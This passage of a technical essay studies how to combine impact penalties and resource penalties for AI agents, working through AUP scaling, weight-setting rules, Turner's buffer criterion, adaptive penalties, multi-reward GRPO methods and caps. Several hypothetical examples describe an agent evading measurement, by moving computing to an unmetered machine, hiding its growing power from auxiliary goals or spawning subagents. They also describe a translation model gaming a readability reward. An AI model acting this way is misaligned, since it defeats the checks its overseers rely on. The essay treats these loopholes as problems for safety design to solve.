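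For example, suppose an agent with *w* units of a resource can achieve w/(w + 100). It needs 100 units to reach 0.5, 900 to reach 0.9 and 9,900 to reach 0.99. AUP's ratio is 0.8 for the improvement from 0.5 to 0.9 and only 0.1 for the improvement from 0.9 to 0.99, although the first takes 800 more units and the second takes 9,000. A fixed penalty per unit is about 11 times as large for the second improvement as for the first.

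This argument is weaker for versions of AUP without the scale. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* leaves it out because its method adjusts λ while the agent runs. In the square-root example, the raw change in attainable utility from gaining 10 units falls about tenfold, from 0.49 at a stock of 100 to 0.05 at a stock of 10,000. When AUP divides by the scale, the drop is about a hundredfold. If attainable utility were proportional to the stock, the raw change wouldn't fall.

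A fixed penalty per server acquired also penalizes large operations for routine replacements. An agent that runs 10,000 servers might need to replace 100 broken ones every week. At 0.00067 per server, the penalty would be 0.067 each week, even though the agent becomes no more powerful.

### Two noisy measures of one harm

The case for keeping two overlapping penalties is strongest when the designer is worried about a single harm, such as the agent becoming too powerful, and treats both as imperfect measurements of it. Averaging two measurements can give a better estimate than either one alone, though the second weight may need to be small.

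First, the designer has to convert both measurements into the same units of harm. Suppose each is right on average, the impact measure has a typical error of 0.3 (its standard deviation), the resource measure has a typical error of 0.6, and the errors are independent. If the impact measure gets a share *v* of the weight and the resource measure gets the rest, the error of the average is

$$\sqrt{v^2(0.3)^2+(1-v)^2(0.6)^2}$$

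This is smallest when *v* = 0.8, where it is about 0.27. The best weights are therefore 0.8 for impact and 0.2 for resources, and they reduce the error by about a tenth compared with the impact measure alone. (The formula is standard statistics, and the error sizes are hypothetical.)

The weights have to add up to one. Giving both measurements full weight doubles the average charge, which is the double counting described earlier. Halving that total restores the right average, but the error is then 0.34, higher than with the impact measure alone, because equal weights give the less accurate measurement too much influence.

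The intended penalty for the server lease paid for by the finance department was 0.10, which is the impact of 0.20 multiplied by the impact weight λ of 0.5. Each of the four servers accounted for 0.05 of the impact. If the designer multiplies λ by 0.8, it falls to 0.4, and the remaining fifth becomes a resource weight of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.005 per server. The lease's penalty is then 0.08 for impact plus 0.02 for the four servers, for the same total of 0.10.

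The benefit depends heavily on whether the errors really are independent:

| Correlation between the errors | Weight on impact | Weight on resources | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 71% | 29% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0.30 |

If the two measures' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the resource measure adds nothing. Some errors have a common cause. Both measures give zero when the agent uses few resources to delete a database that no auxiliary goal depends on, and both miss a subagent that gathers its resources elsewhere. Other errors seem less related; for example, a meter's count of servers doesn't depend on how well the agent learned its auxiliary values.

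No published experiment has measured the correlation, but results from SafeLife suggest that different penalties can fail in different settings. Turner and colleagues compared AUP with Wainwright and Eckersley's cruder penalty on changed cells. When the task was to remove unwanted cells, AUP eliminated only about a quarter of the side effects. The cruder penalty eliminated far more, but its agent earned less reward. In levels with random growth, the cruder penalty usually left the agent wandering without earning reward. The AUP agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty and earned 111% of its reward. The cruder penalty isn't a resource term, so these results show only that an impact measure's accuracy can change between environments, which means that the best weights for one environment may be wrong for another.

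The calculation also assumes that errors happen by chance, but the agent chooses plans partly for their low measured penalty. Suppose Turner's loophole lets the agent cause a harm of 1 while the impact measure stays at zero. Even if the resource measure is exactly right, the total penalty is only a fifth of what was intended, because the resource measure has a weight of 0.2. Weights that minimize the average error can therefore give weak protection against a loophole. A designer who expects the agent to find one might want a larger resource weight, although this would make the agent more over-conservative on ordinary plans.

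### Testing whether the resource term is redundant

To decide whether to keep the resource term, a designer can check if resource use still predicts harm across plausible plans once measured impact is known. Under the test in Dodgson and colleagues' manual, the designer instead considers whether they care about a criterion for its own sake. Hardly anyone cares about the number of servers for its own sake, but that number could still help predict harm that the impact measure missed.

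To run the test, the designer collects a range of plans and has people judge the harm of each one without seeing its resource use. The next step is to compare plans with about the same measured impact. If the plans that use more resources tend to be more harmful, the resource term adds information. The examples so far give all three possible results:

| Plans with about the same measured impact | Resource use | More harmful plan | Effect of a resource term |
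|---|---|---|---|
| Lease four fast servers, or eight at half the speed | 4 or 8 servers | Neither | Redundant |
| Convert the archive without a backup, or with one, when the agent's model overlooks the risk of corruption | 10 or 10.5 server-hours | The one without a backup | Makes the choice worse |
| Expand by 10% from a stock of 100, or from a stock of 10,000 | 10 or 1,000 units | Probably the larger expansion | Adds protection |

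A simple correlation between resource use and harm can't replace this comparison, because the impact measure may already account for all of that correlation. With enough plans, the designer can fit a regression that predicts harm from both measures and check the coefficient for resources. In the example with two noisy measures, this coefficient is positive when the errors are independent and zero when their correlation is 0.5. If the coefficient is negative, as in the backup example, a resource term penalizes the safer plans.

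The result may also differ between resources; money, for example, might pass the test while storage space fails. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a resource can be irrelevant to an agent's goal or bring its own constraints and risks, and that power in Turner's formal sense isn't a count of resources.

The choice of plans matters as much as the statistics. If the designer collects only ordinary jobs, none will involve a subagent or a machine that hides the agent's power. The impact measure works well on ordinary jobs, so the resource term may look redundant. The sample should therefore include plans that people or other AI systems designed to cause harm while keeping measured impact low. It should also include agents with very different amounts of resources, since a test on an agent with 100 units reveals little about one with 10,000.

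## Setting the two weights together

The simplest way to avoid double charging is to decide first what a unit of resource should cost the agent in total. The resource term then adds only what the impact penalty leaves out. If the designer wants a total price of p per unit, the resource weight is

$$\mu=\max(p-\lambda k,\;0)$$

where λk is the implied resource price. With p = 0.01, λ = 1 and k = 0.005, the impact penalty already charges 0.005 per unit, so μ should be 0.005. A designer who ignored the overlap and set μ to 0.01 would charge 0.015. (This rule is arithmetic on the combined objective and not a published method.)

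With λ = 3, the impact penalty alone is 0.015 per unit, which is 50% too high even if μ is zero. The designer could lower λ to 2, but that would also cut the penalty for broken vases and deleted files by a third. Setting μ to −0.005 would bring the total penalty down to 0.01, but only if the estimate of k is right. If k is really 0.001, the total is 0.003 − 0.005 = −0.002 and the agent earns reward for every unit it acquires, so the rule does not let μ go below zero.

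The target p has to cover every harm the designer wants to penalize. When the finance department paid for the server lease, the implied penalty was 0.025 per server. If the designer worries only about the agent's power and thinks 0.025 is enough, μ should be zero, because a positive μ would count that harm twice. If the designer also wants to add a penalty of 0.02 per server for the invoice, p is 0.045 and μ is 0.02.

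### Why k needs regular updates

Under AUP with SCALE, k falls as the agent's stock of resources grows. The table uses the earlier square-root example with λ = 1 and p = 0.01.

| Agent's stock | k | Correct μ | Total price if μ stays at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 | 0.0055 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00995 | 0.00505 |

If the designer sets μ once, at a stock of 100, an agent whose stock grows a hundredfold receives about half the intended penalty. If the agent loses half its stock, the penalty is 50% larger than intended.

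To estimate k, the designer can compare the measured impact of two plans that differ by one unit of the resource. The comparison has to match the choice the agent faces. For the one-time server offer, k was 0.05 per server, but for a standing offer it was about 0.004. With λ = 0.5 and a target of 0.03 per server, μ should be 0.005 for the one-time offer and about 0.028 for the standing offer.

The units also have to match. For a charge on holdings, the implied price of the earlier lease was about 0.0028 per server-hour, so a target of 0.004 leaves about 0.0012 for μ.

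### Relaxing the penalty slowly

The price rule takes λ as given. Turner proposed a way to set it, for an agent with only an impact penalty: start with an agent so cautious that it does almost nothing, then relax the penalty in small steps until the agent does something useful. He writes the objective as

$$u(\text{plan})-\frac{I(\text{plan})}{R}$$

where *u* is the plan's utility for the task and R equals 1/λ. As R grows, the agent moves to plans with more utility and more impact. It switches to a more ambitious plan once R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility.

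Turner illustrates this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn takes one hour and pays $20, while a newspaper route takes four hours and pays $45. The route pays $11.25 an hour on average, but someone who could mow instead gets only $25 more for three more hours, or about $8.33 an hour. They should take the route only if their time is worth less than that. Turner proves that the agent's options follow the same pattern, so each time the designer relaxes the penalty, the agent gets less extra utility per unit of extra impact.

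The method relies on a gap between reasonable plans and catastrophic ones. Suppose the agent adopts a reasonable plan by the time R reaches R₁, and no catastrophe becomes its best option before R₂. The gap has a buffer of *b* if R₂ is at least (1 + *b*)R₁. For utilities between 0 and 1, Turner's simplified criterion for such a buffer is

$$\frac{\text{smallest impact of a catastrophe}}{\text{largest impact of a reasonable plan}}\;\ge\;\frac{1+b}{\Delta u}$$

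where Δu is the difference in utility between the best and worst reasonable plans. The denominator on the left can leave out any plan that another plan beats on utility without having more impact.

In Turner's example, catastrophes have at least 10 times the impact of reasonable plans and Δu is 0.3. Since 10 × 0.3 = 3, the buffer is 2. If reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, the agent adopts one by the time λ has fallen to 0.3, and no catastrophe is optimal until λ falls to 0.1. The designer can therefore overshoot 0.3 by a factor of three.

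A refined criterion also accounts for the need for a catastrophe to beat the reasonable plans, which is harder than beating inaction. If the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4, a catastrophe adds at most 0.6 in utility and at least 9 in impact, so R₂ is at least 15. R₁ is still 3.33, and the ratio between them is 4.5. Turner calls this a buffer of 4.5, but under his own definition the ratio is 1 + *b*, so the buffer *b* is 3.5.

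The designer can use the criterion without listing every plan, but needs a believable estimate of the impact ratio, and Turner accepts that this estimate will be informal. The buffer doesn't determine a safe starting value for R, because R = 1 might already be high enough to allow a catastrophe. Turner suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time.

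The bound on utility matters too. One reader imagined a plan with an impact of 10<sup>50</sup> and a utility of 10<sup>1000</sup>, large enough to outweigh almost any penalty. Turner answered that utility can't exceed 1. An agent that earns 1 for every video it converts can exceed that limit unless the designer caps or rescales its total reward.

### How a resource term changes the gap

Turner's criterion also works for the combined objective if the total charge, λI + μC, takes the place of impact. (He doesn't make this extension.) Suppose the largest reasonable plan has an impact of 1 and uses 1 unit of resources, while the smallest catastrophe has an impact of 10 and uses 2 units. Let *s* be the resource term's share of the charge for the reasonable plan. The ratio between the two charges is then a weighted average:

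$$\frac{10\lambda+2\mu}{\lambda+\mu}=10(1-s)+2s$$

| Resource share *s* | Ratio of charges | Buffer with Δu = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | No guarantee |

With equal weights, the ratio falls from 10 to 6 and the buffer from 2 to 0.8. The resource term penalizes the catastrophe more than the reasonable plan, but adding it makes the two harder to distinguish because it separates them less sharply than the impact term does.

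If the catastrophe also used 10 times the resources, the ratio would stay at 10 for any weights. The agent would start out too cautious, but the designer would correct this by relaxing the penalties further. Under Turner's method, a resource term is therefore harmless if it is perfectly redundant with the impact penalty, but not if the two are weakly related.

A resource term can widen the gap only if it separates the catastrophe with the smallest impact from reasonable plans better than impact does. It doesn't have to be the better measure overall. Suppose a reasonable plan has an impact of 1 and uses 1 unit of resources, and there are two possible catastrophes. In the first, the agent keeps its growing power from showing up in the auxiliary goals, so the measured impact is only 4, but it uses 20 units of resources. In the second, it destroys something valuable, with an impact of 20, but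 uses only 4 units of resources. Either penalty alone gives a ratio of 4 and a buffer of 0.2. With equal weights, each catastrophe has a total penalty of 24, compared with 2 for the reasonable plan, so the ratio is 12 and the buffer is 2.6.

The designer also has to relax both weights by the same factor. If they start out equal and the designer lowers λ to a third without changing μ, the resource share in the table's example rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the buffer falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The price rule would make this worse if p stayed fixed, because it raises μ whenever λ falls. So p should fall in proportion to λ, except for any part that represents a real bill. That part is a cost of the task, and the designer can subtract it from *u* instead.

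### Adjusting the penalty from observed harm

Turner's method needs an estimate of the gap before the agent starts. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati adjust the weight while the agent runs:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here ℓ<sub>t</sub> is the harm observed at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average rate of harm the designer accepts, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a step with a harm of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when the agent causes a harm of 1 on one step in ten.

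The penalty has the same form as AUP's, but it can use scores from any set of evaluators in place of attainable utilities. Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* steps the average harm is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{n}$$

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always take the baseline action. The proof assumes that this action is harmless, but makes no assumption about how situations arise. The bound can be loose at first. If λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, it allows an average of 0.21 after 100 steps for a target of 0.10, and 0.111 after 1,000.

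They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each available action was. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and only violations beyond that minimum counted as harm. Each result in the table averages ten runs of 100 steps.

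| Target | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates came close to their targets without anyone choosing λ by hand. A 15% target did not reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but it reduced reward by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*. Sonnet 4.5 labeled the violations, so the controller limited the rate of violations the model detected, which may differ from the true rate.

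In a separate grid world, an agent moved among animals whose numbers changed with the seasons. Overman and Bayati compared their adaptive method with AUP at a fixed λ of 0.2, in one 70-step run per season. In summer, when animals were common, the fixed agent did more harm than the adaptive one (88 against 61). In winter, the fixed agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells. The adaptive agent visited 36 but did nearly three times as much harm (55 against 19). Its controller is set to a target rate of harm, so it relaxes the penalty when harm becomes rare.

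That makes the method a poor defense against rare catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. In *Hero of Kendrickstone* with a 10% target, λ peaked at 0.57 on average. From there, 57 harmless steps in a row would bring it back to zero, and an agent that then got its first chance to delete a database would face no penalty for doing so. Turner's buffer deals with catastrophes before they happen, while online adjustment suits small harms that happen often enough to measure.

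With a resource term, μ has to change whenever the controller changes λ. For example, with k = 0.005 and p = 0.01, μ should be 0.01 when λ is zero and about 0.0071 when λ is 0.57. Otherwise, each ethical violation would also increase the total penalty on server use.

### Why one overall weight isn't enough

A designer who skipped these calculations and let the controller tune one multiplier, *m*, in front of both penalties would correct how cautious the agent is overall but leave the ratio between the penalties wrong.

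In the earlier video archive example, rescaling equal weights never makes the agent choose the careful plan. The agent picks the quick plan until *m* reaches about 1.67 and does nothing above that.

Now suppose the quick plan corrupts recordings on 40% of jobs and the careful plan on 10%, and the designer accepts 10%. The controller would settle near *m* = 1.67, where the agent does about a quarter of the jobs, all of them the quick way, and refuses the rest. With only the impact penalty, the agent could do every job the careful way and cause harm at the same rate. The guarantee would hold in both cases, so a designer who checked only the rate of harm wouldn't notice the problem. (The corruption rates are hypothetical.)

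Statistics has a precedent for correcting two overlapping penalties. An Alignment Forum post, *four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, compares impact penalties to regularizers, terms that keep a statistical model from fitting its data too closely. Two regularization methods are ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of a model's coefficients, and the lasso, which penalizes their absolute values. Zou and Hastie (2005) combined the two penalties in the elastic net and found that the simple version shrinks coefficients twice, which adds bias without reducing variance much.

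Their correction multiplies the fitted coefficients by 1 + λ₂, where λ₂ is the ridge weight. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated and standardized predictors, suppose a coefficient is 3 without any penalty. A lasso penalty that subtracts 1 reduces it to 2, and a ridge weight of 1 then halves it to 1. Multiplying by 1 + 1 returns the coefficient to 2, the value the lasso alone would have given.

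This works because a statistician can rescale a coefficient after fitting the model, but nobody can turn a quick plan into a careful one after the agent has carried it out. Zou and Hastie chose the balance between the penalties by trying combinations of both weights and keeping the one that predicted best on data left out of the fit. A designer could similarly test a grid of λ and μ values on tasks where people have already judged which plans are harmful.

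### Combining several rewards in language models

Language model developers face a similar problem when they train with several rewards, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each answer.

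**Equalizing scales.** Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed in *MO-GRPO* that the reward with the largest variance can dominate this sum. They trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them.

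But equal scales don't prevent double counting. Suppose an agent has three equally scaled terms: a task reward, an impact penalty and a resource penalty. If all three are uncorrelated, the formula of Ichihara and colleagues gives each a correlation of 0.58 with the advantage. If the two penalties instead have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, theirs rise to 0.87 and the task reward's falls to 0.46. (The formula is published, but this application isn't.)

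Changing a weight may also do less than the designer expects. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026), which also scales each reward separately, trained models to solve math problems within 4,000 tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the method cut the share of over-long answers on a hard competition test from 85.6% to 0.2%, while accuracy fell from 55.4% to 53.1%. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the over-long share by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. *GDPO* attributes this to short answers being much easier to learn than correct ones, so the model maximizes the length reward first, almost regardless of its weight. A designer who halves μ to remove double counting should check whether the agent's behavior changes.

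**Rescaling the total.** *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sum of rewards but divides it by a number that grows with the correlations between them. For two rewards, the divisor is about 1.41 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are perfectly correlated. The method improved results in coding, where many rewards overlap because a program has to compile before it can run and run before it can pass its tests. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of LeetCode problems with this method, up from 15.8% under GRPO. But the method leaves the relative weights unchanged and, within each group of answers, alters only the size of the update, so, like the single multiplier, it can't correct a wrong ratio.

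**Removing the correlation.** In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that adding two overlapping rewards can count the same variation twice. Before adding rewards, they apply whitening, which transforms correlated rewards into uncorrelated ones. They used it to train LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, with length rewards for math, coding and writing. In a smaller model, adding only whitening to the separate scaling of each reward raised an instruction-following score from 78.6 to 81.3 and a math score from 58.5 to 60.3, with little change in coding.

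Whitening two equally weighted rewards multiplies both weights by the same number, so it can't change which answer scores higher. It starts to matter when there is a third term. The table returns to the agent with three equally weighted terms, whose two penalties have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the task reward. The last column shows the total charge when both penalties rise by one standard deviation. (The figures follow from the published formulas.)

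| Method | Weight on each penalty | Total charge |
|---|---|---|
| Equalize scales and add | 1 | 2 |
| Whitening | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| Regression weights | 0.53 | 1.05 |

Whitening removes only about half of the double counting. Regression weights remove nearly all of it, because they correct for the correlation more strongly. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) mentions regression weights as an alternative but doesn't test them.

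Unequal weights create a more serious problem because whitening can make the smaller weight negative. Olaleye and colleagues prove that this happens to two rewards with weights *a* and *b*, where *a* is larger, if their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). They saw the effect when training a model on math problems, with a weight of 1 for correct answers and 0.3 for correct answers in the requested format. The threshold for those weights is 0.55, and the two rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. The average format reward then fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising, because training favored correct answers in the wrong format.

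For an agent with an impact weight of 1 and a resource weight of 0.3, a negative adjusted resource weight would reward the agent for using more resources at the same level of impact. It might earn reward just by leaving idle servers running. Regression weights would turn negative even sooner, at a correlation above 0.3. The price rule avoids this by keeping μ at or above zero. Olaleye and colleagues suggest a similar floor for whitening but haven't tested it.

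Their other results are also weak evidence for whitening. With three rewards for using software tools, their method's training reward was 3.8% higher than that of Liu and colleagues' method, but its accuracy on new problems was slightly lower (0.438 against 0.446, which could be chance). With four rewards, accuracy was about 0.03 lower. The method also changed how the rewards were scaled, so whitening may not have caused either result. They recommend merging rewards that measure nearly the same thing, or leaving them unwhitened.

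None of these experiments included an impact penalty, and the ones with tools rewarded correct calls without penalizing each call. Whitening also relies only on correlation, so it would reduce the penalties for a lease's servers and for its invoice even if the designer cares about both. Olaleye and colleagues note that correlation needs no correction if the weights are meant to apply to the raw rewards.

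## Using limits or priorities instead of a sum

A designer can also keep both measures without adding them together. One way is to charge for impact and put a cap on resources. Another is to charge only the larger of the two amounts, and a third is to rank the measures in a fixed order. The table applies each method to the careful and quick plans for the video archive, with λ = μ = 1 wherever a weight applies. (The results follow from the definitions and are not published.)

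| Rule | Careful plan | Quick plan | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add both charges | 0.2 | 0.4 | Quick |
| Charge for impact, cap computing at 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Careful |
| Charge for impact, cap computing at 0.5 | Over the cap | 0.5 | Quick |
| Charge only the larger amount | 0.4 | 0.5 | Quick |
| Least impact first, then least computing | Impact 0.2 | Impact 0.5 | Careful |
| Least computing first, then least impact | Computing 0.6 | Computing 0.1 | Quick |

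The last two rules compare only plans that complete the task, because doing nothing would otherwise win under both.

### A cap on computing

The careful plan uses 0.6 units of computing, so a cap of 0.7 allows it without adding a penalty. A cap of 0.5 rules it out, and the agent overwrites the original recordings, as it did when the designer added a resource penalty.

A Markov decision process with a limit like this is called a constrained Markov decision process. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject is about a single controller with several objectives, such as minimizing delays and maximizing throughput, according to its publisher, Routledge.

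The effect of a cap depends on its shadow price, which is how much better the agent could do with one more unit of the capped resource. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* give the example of a firm that makes goods from limited raw materials. The shadow price of a material is the extra profit the firm could make with one more unit, which is zero if the firm has some left over. Similarly, a cap of 0.7 adds nothing to the implied resource price, λk, because the careful plan leaves 0.1 units unused.

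When the cap binds, the result depends on whether it applies to each job or to the average across jobs. Constrained decision processes usually limit an expected value, so the agent can meet the limit by mixing plans.

| Cap | Plan if the cap applies to each job | Plans if the cap applies to the average | Shadow price of the average cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Careful | Careful on every job | 0 |
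| 0.5 | Quick | Careful on 80% of jobs, quick on 20% | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | Quick | Careful on 40%, quick on 60% | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | None | Quick on 50%, nothing on 50% | 5 |

The shadow price of 0.6 is also the resource weight at which the agent switched from the careful plan to the quick one under the combined objective. A binding cap therefore acts like a resource penalty whose size the designer hasn't chosen. The designer can use the shadow price to check the cap. If an extra unit of computing would improve the agent's result by 0.6 but cause only 0.1 of harm, the cap is too tight.

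Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, point out two awkward features of constrained decision processes. The best policy may need to choose at random, as in the mixtures above, and it may depend on where the agent is likely to start. For example, suppose half of the agent's runs begin with no archive to convert. Using the careful plan on every archive would then average 0.3 units per run, so a cap of 0.5 would no longer bind. The best way to handle an archive therefore depends on how often the agent's runs include one.

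*Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method that checks the limit from every possible starting state. The agent would then not be allowed extra computing on busy days because it had used little on idle ones. This removes the dependence on other runs but also makes the agent more conservative.

### Enforcing the cap with a price

Training methods often turn a limit back into a penalty. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) multiplies the difference between the average of the limited quantity and the limit by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and slowly raises the weight until the agent meets the limit. For the server agent with a cap of 0.7, the weight could stay at zero.

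With an average cap of 0.5, no fixed penalty weight reliably produces the 80/20 mixture. The agent always chooses the careful plan below 0.6 and the quick one above it, and is indifferent at exactly 0.6. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the weight rises or falls depending on whether the agent has met its target so far. The server agent could then alternate between the plans as the weight moved around 0.6.

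A softer option is to penalize only computing above the cap. If the cap is 0.5 per job and the penalty is 1 per unit of excess, the careful plan loses 0.1 but still scores higher, 0.7 to 0.5. It stays ahead as long as the penalty is below 3 per unit. The designer can therefore set a soft cap slightly too low and still have the careful plan chosen.

A soft cap can also be as strict as a hard one. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), which trains controllers to stay within road boundaries, uses a linear penalty for violations. Such a penalty keeps the controller within the limit whenever possible, provided it is higher than the shadow price. For the average cap of 0.5, any penalty above 0.6 per unit of excess is enough.

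A quadratic charge works less well because it is almost zero just above the limit. With a charge of 10 times the squared excess, the agent would exceed the average cap by 0.03. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth charges like this typically match a hard limit only as their weight goes to infinity, and that large weights can make an agent overly conservative.

Caps also depend on metering all of the agent's computing. With a cap of 0.5 per job, the agent could move 0.1 units of computing to an unmetered machine, which would bring the careful plan within the cap and gain the agent 0.3. It could bring a harmful plan within the cap the same way. With a cap of 0.7, the agent would gain nothing by hiding computing from the meter, whereas a charge on every unit always gives it a reason to do so.

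Below the cap, extra computing carries only its implied penalty. If that penalty is zero, an agent with a cap of 0.7 units has no reason to prefer a plan that uses 0.6 over an equally good one that uses 0.7.

### Limits and weights on impact

The designer could instead cap impact and penalize computing. With an impact cap of 0.3 and μ = 1, the careful plan scores 0.4 and the quick plan exceeds the cap. But if the cap is 0.6, both plans are allowed and the quick one scores higher, 0.9 to 0.4, because impact below the cap is not penalized.

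Turner compared the two ways of restricting impact for an agent with no resource term. The limited agent chooses the highest-utility plan whose impact is at most R. The weighted agent maximizes utility minus impact/R. When R is very small, both choose a plan with minimal impact, and when R is large enough, both behave like ordinary maximizers.

Turner proved that any plan the weighted agent chooses at some value of R is also one that the limited agent chooses at some value, and that the plans appear in the same order. But the limited agent can also choose plans that the weighted agent never would. In his odd-jobs example, mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. Suppose someone also offers babysitting at $26 for two hours. A person with a limit of two hours would take it, but a person who puts a price on each hour never would, because whenever the extra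 $6 justifies a second hour, the newspaper route is better still.

Turner focused on the weighted form because it tends to leave a wider margin between reasonable plans and catastrophes. For example, suppose a reasonable plan has a utility of 0.6 and an impact of 1, while a catastrophe has a utility of 0.9 and an impact of 4. The limited agent adopts the reasonable plan at R = 1 and the catastrophe at R = 4. The weighted agent adopts them at about R = 1.67 and R = 10, so the designer can overshoot the R needed for the reasonable plan by a factor of six, instead of four, before the agent adopts the catastrophe.

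This advantage disappears if the reasonable plan is much less useful than the catastrophe. If their utilities are 0.2 and 1, the weighted agent does nothing until R = 4 and then goes straight to the catastrophe. It never adopts the reasonable plan, which would need R = 5 to be worth doing. The limited agent would still choose the reasonable plan at any R from 1 up to 4. (These two examples aren't Turner's. His buffer criterion excludes the second one.)

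### Charging only the larger amount

Under the maximum rule, the agent's score is

$$R-\max(\lambda I,\;\mu C)$$

If impact comes only from resources, at a constant rate k, the total charge per unit is the larger of λk and μ. This matches the total under the price rule, but the designer only has to set μ once, to the target price p. For the agent whose k falls as it grows richer, the total charge stays at 0.01 per unit at a stock of 100, 1,000 or 10,000, with no new estimates of k.

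The rule prevents stacking but doesn't guarantee the right choice between plans. The careful plan has a penalty of 0.6 for computing and the quick plan has a penalty of 0.5 for impact, so the agent chooses the quick plan. It would choose the careful plan only if μ were below about 0.83λ, which is still an improvement on the sum, where μ had to be below 0.6λ.

A larger problem is that the smaller penalty has no effect. The careful plan already incurs a penalty of 0.6 for computing, so the agent could triple the plan's impact from 0.2 to 0.6 without losing any reward, and it would have no incentive to carry out the plan carefully. The maximum rule also penalizes separate harms too little. For the lease that the finance department pays for, a designer who cares about both the agent's extra power and the invoice would want a penalty of 0.18, but the rule gives 0.10.

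A lease's impact charge and its holdings charges rarely fall in the same hour, so a rule that takes the larger charge in each hour still leaves the agent with nearly all of both. The designer can compare totals for the whole plan instead, but the agent then has to keep track of its charges so far to know how much another server will add to its penalty.

The maximum rule resembles *maximin*, which judges an option by its worst score. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) warn that with dozens of objectives, doing nothing would usually rank highest, because almost every action scores badly on something.

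Some softer versions transform each score before adding it to the others. In one version, a gain of *x* counts as ln(1 + *x*) and a loss of *x* counts as 1 − e<sup>*x*</sup>, so large losses weigh more heavily than equally large gains. In the original tests, this version learned faster than a method based on priorities. But it still adds the losses together, so it double counts overlapping penalties. With both weights at 1, the careful plan would score −0.35 and the quick plan −0.06, so the agent would do nothing.

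### Ranking impact above resources

With a *lexicographic* order, the agent compares plans on the first measure and uses the second only to break ties. Because this method never adds the two measures, it cannot penalize the agent twice for the same change, and the designer doesn't need λ or μ.

Exact ties are rare, however, when a measure can take any value. A plan with an impact of 0.199 that uses a thousand servers would beat one with an impact of 0.2 that uses two. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) deals with this by keeping all actions that score within a set margin of the best one at each level before moving to the next. With a margin of 0.1 on impact, the server agent keeps only the careful plan. With a margin of 0.3, it keeps both and then chooses the quick one because it uses less computing. The designer doesn't have to set weights but does have to choose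 a margin, and a small change in that margin can reverse the result.

The priority order must also include the task. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a method that ranks the task first and side effects second, with a slack that limits how much task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. Both video plans earn a reward of 1, so the agent chooses the careful plan even with no slack. If the quick plan earned 1.05, the agent would need a slack of at least 0.05 to choose the careful one.

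Limits and priorities are closely related. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) credits Pineda and colleagues with showing that a constrained decision process can be converted into a sequence of ranked problems with slack.

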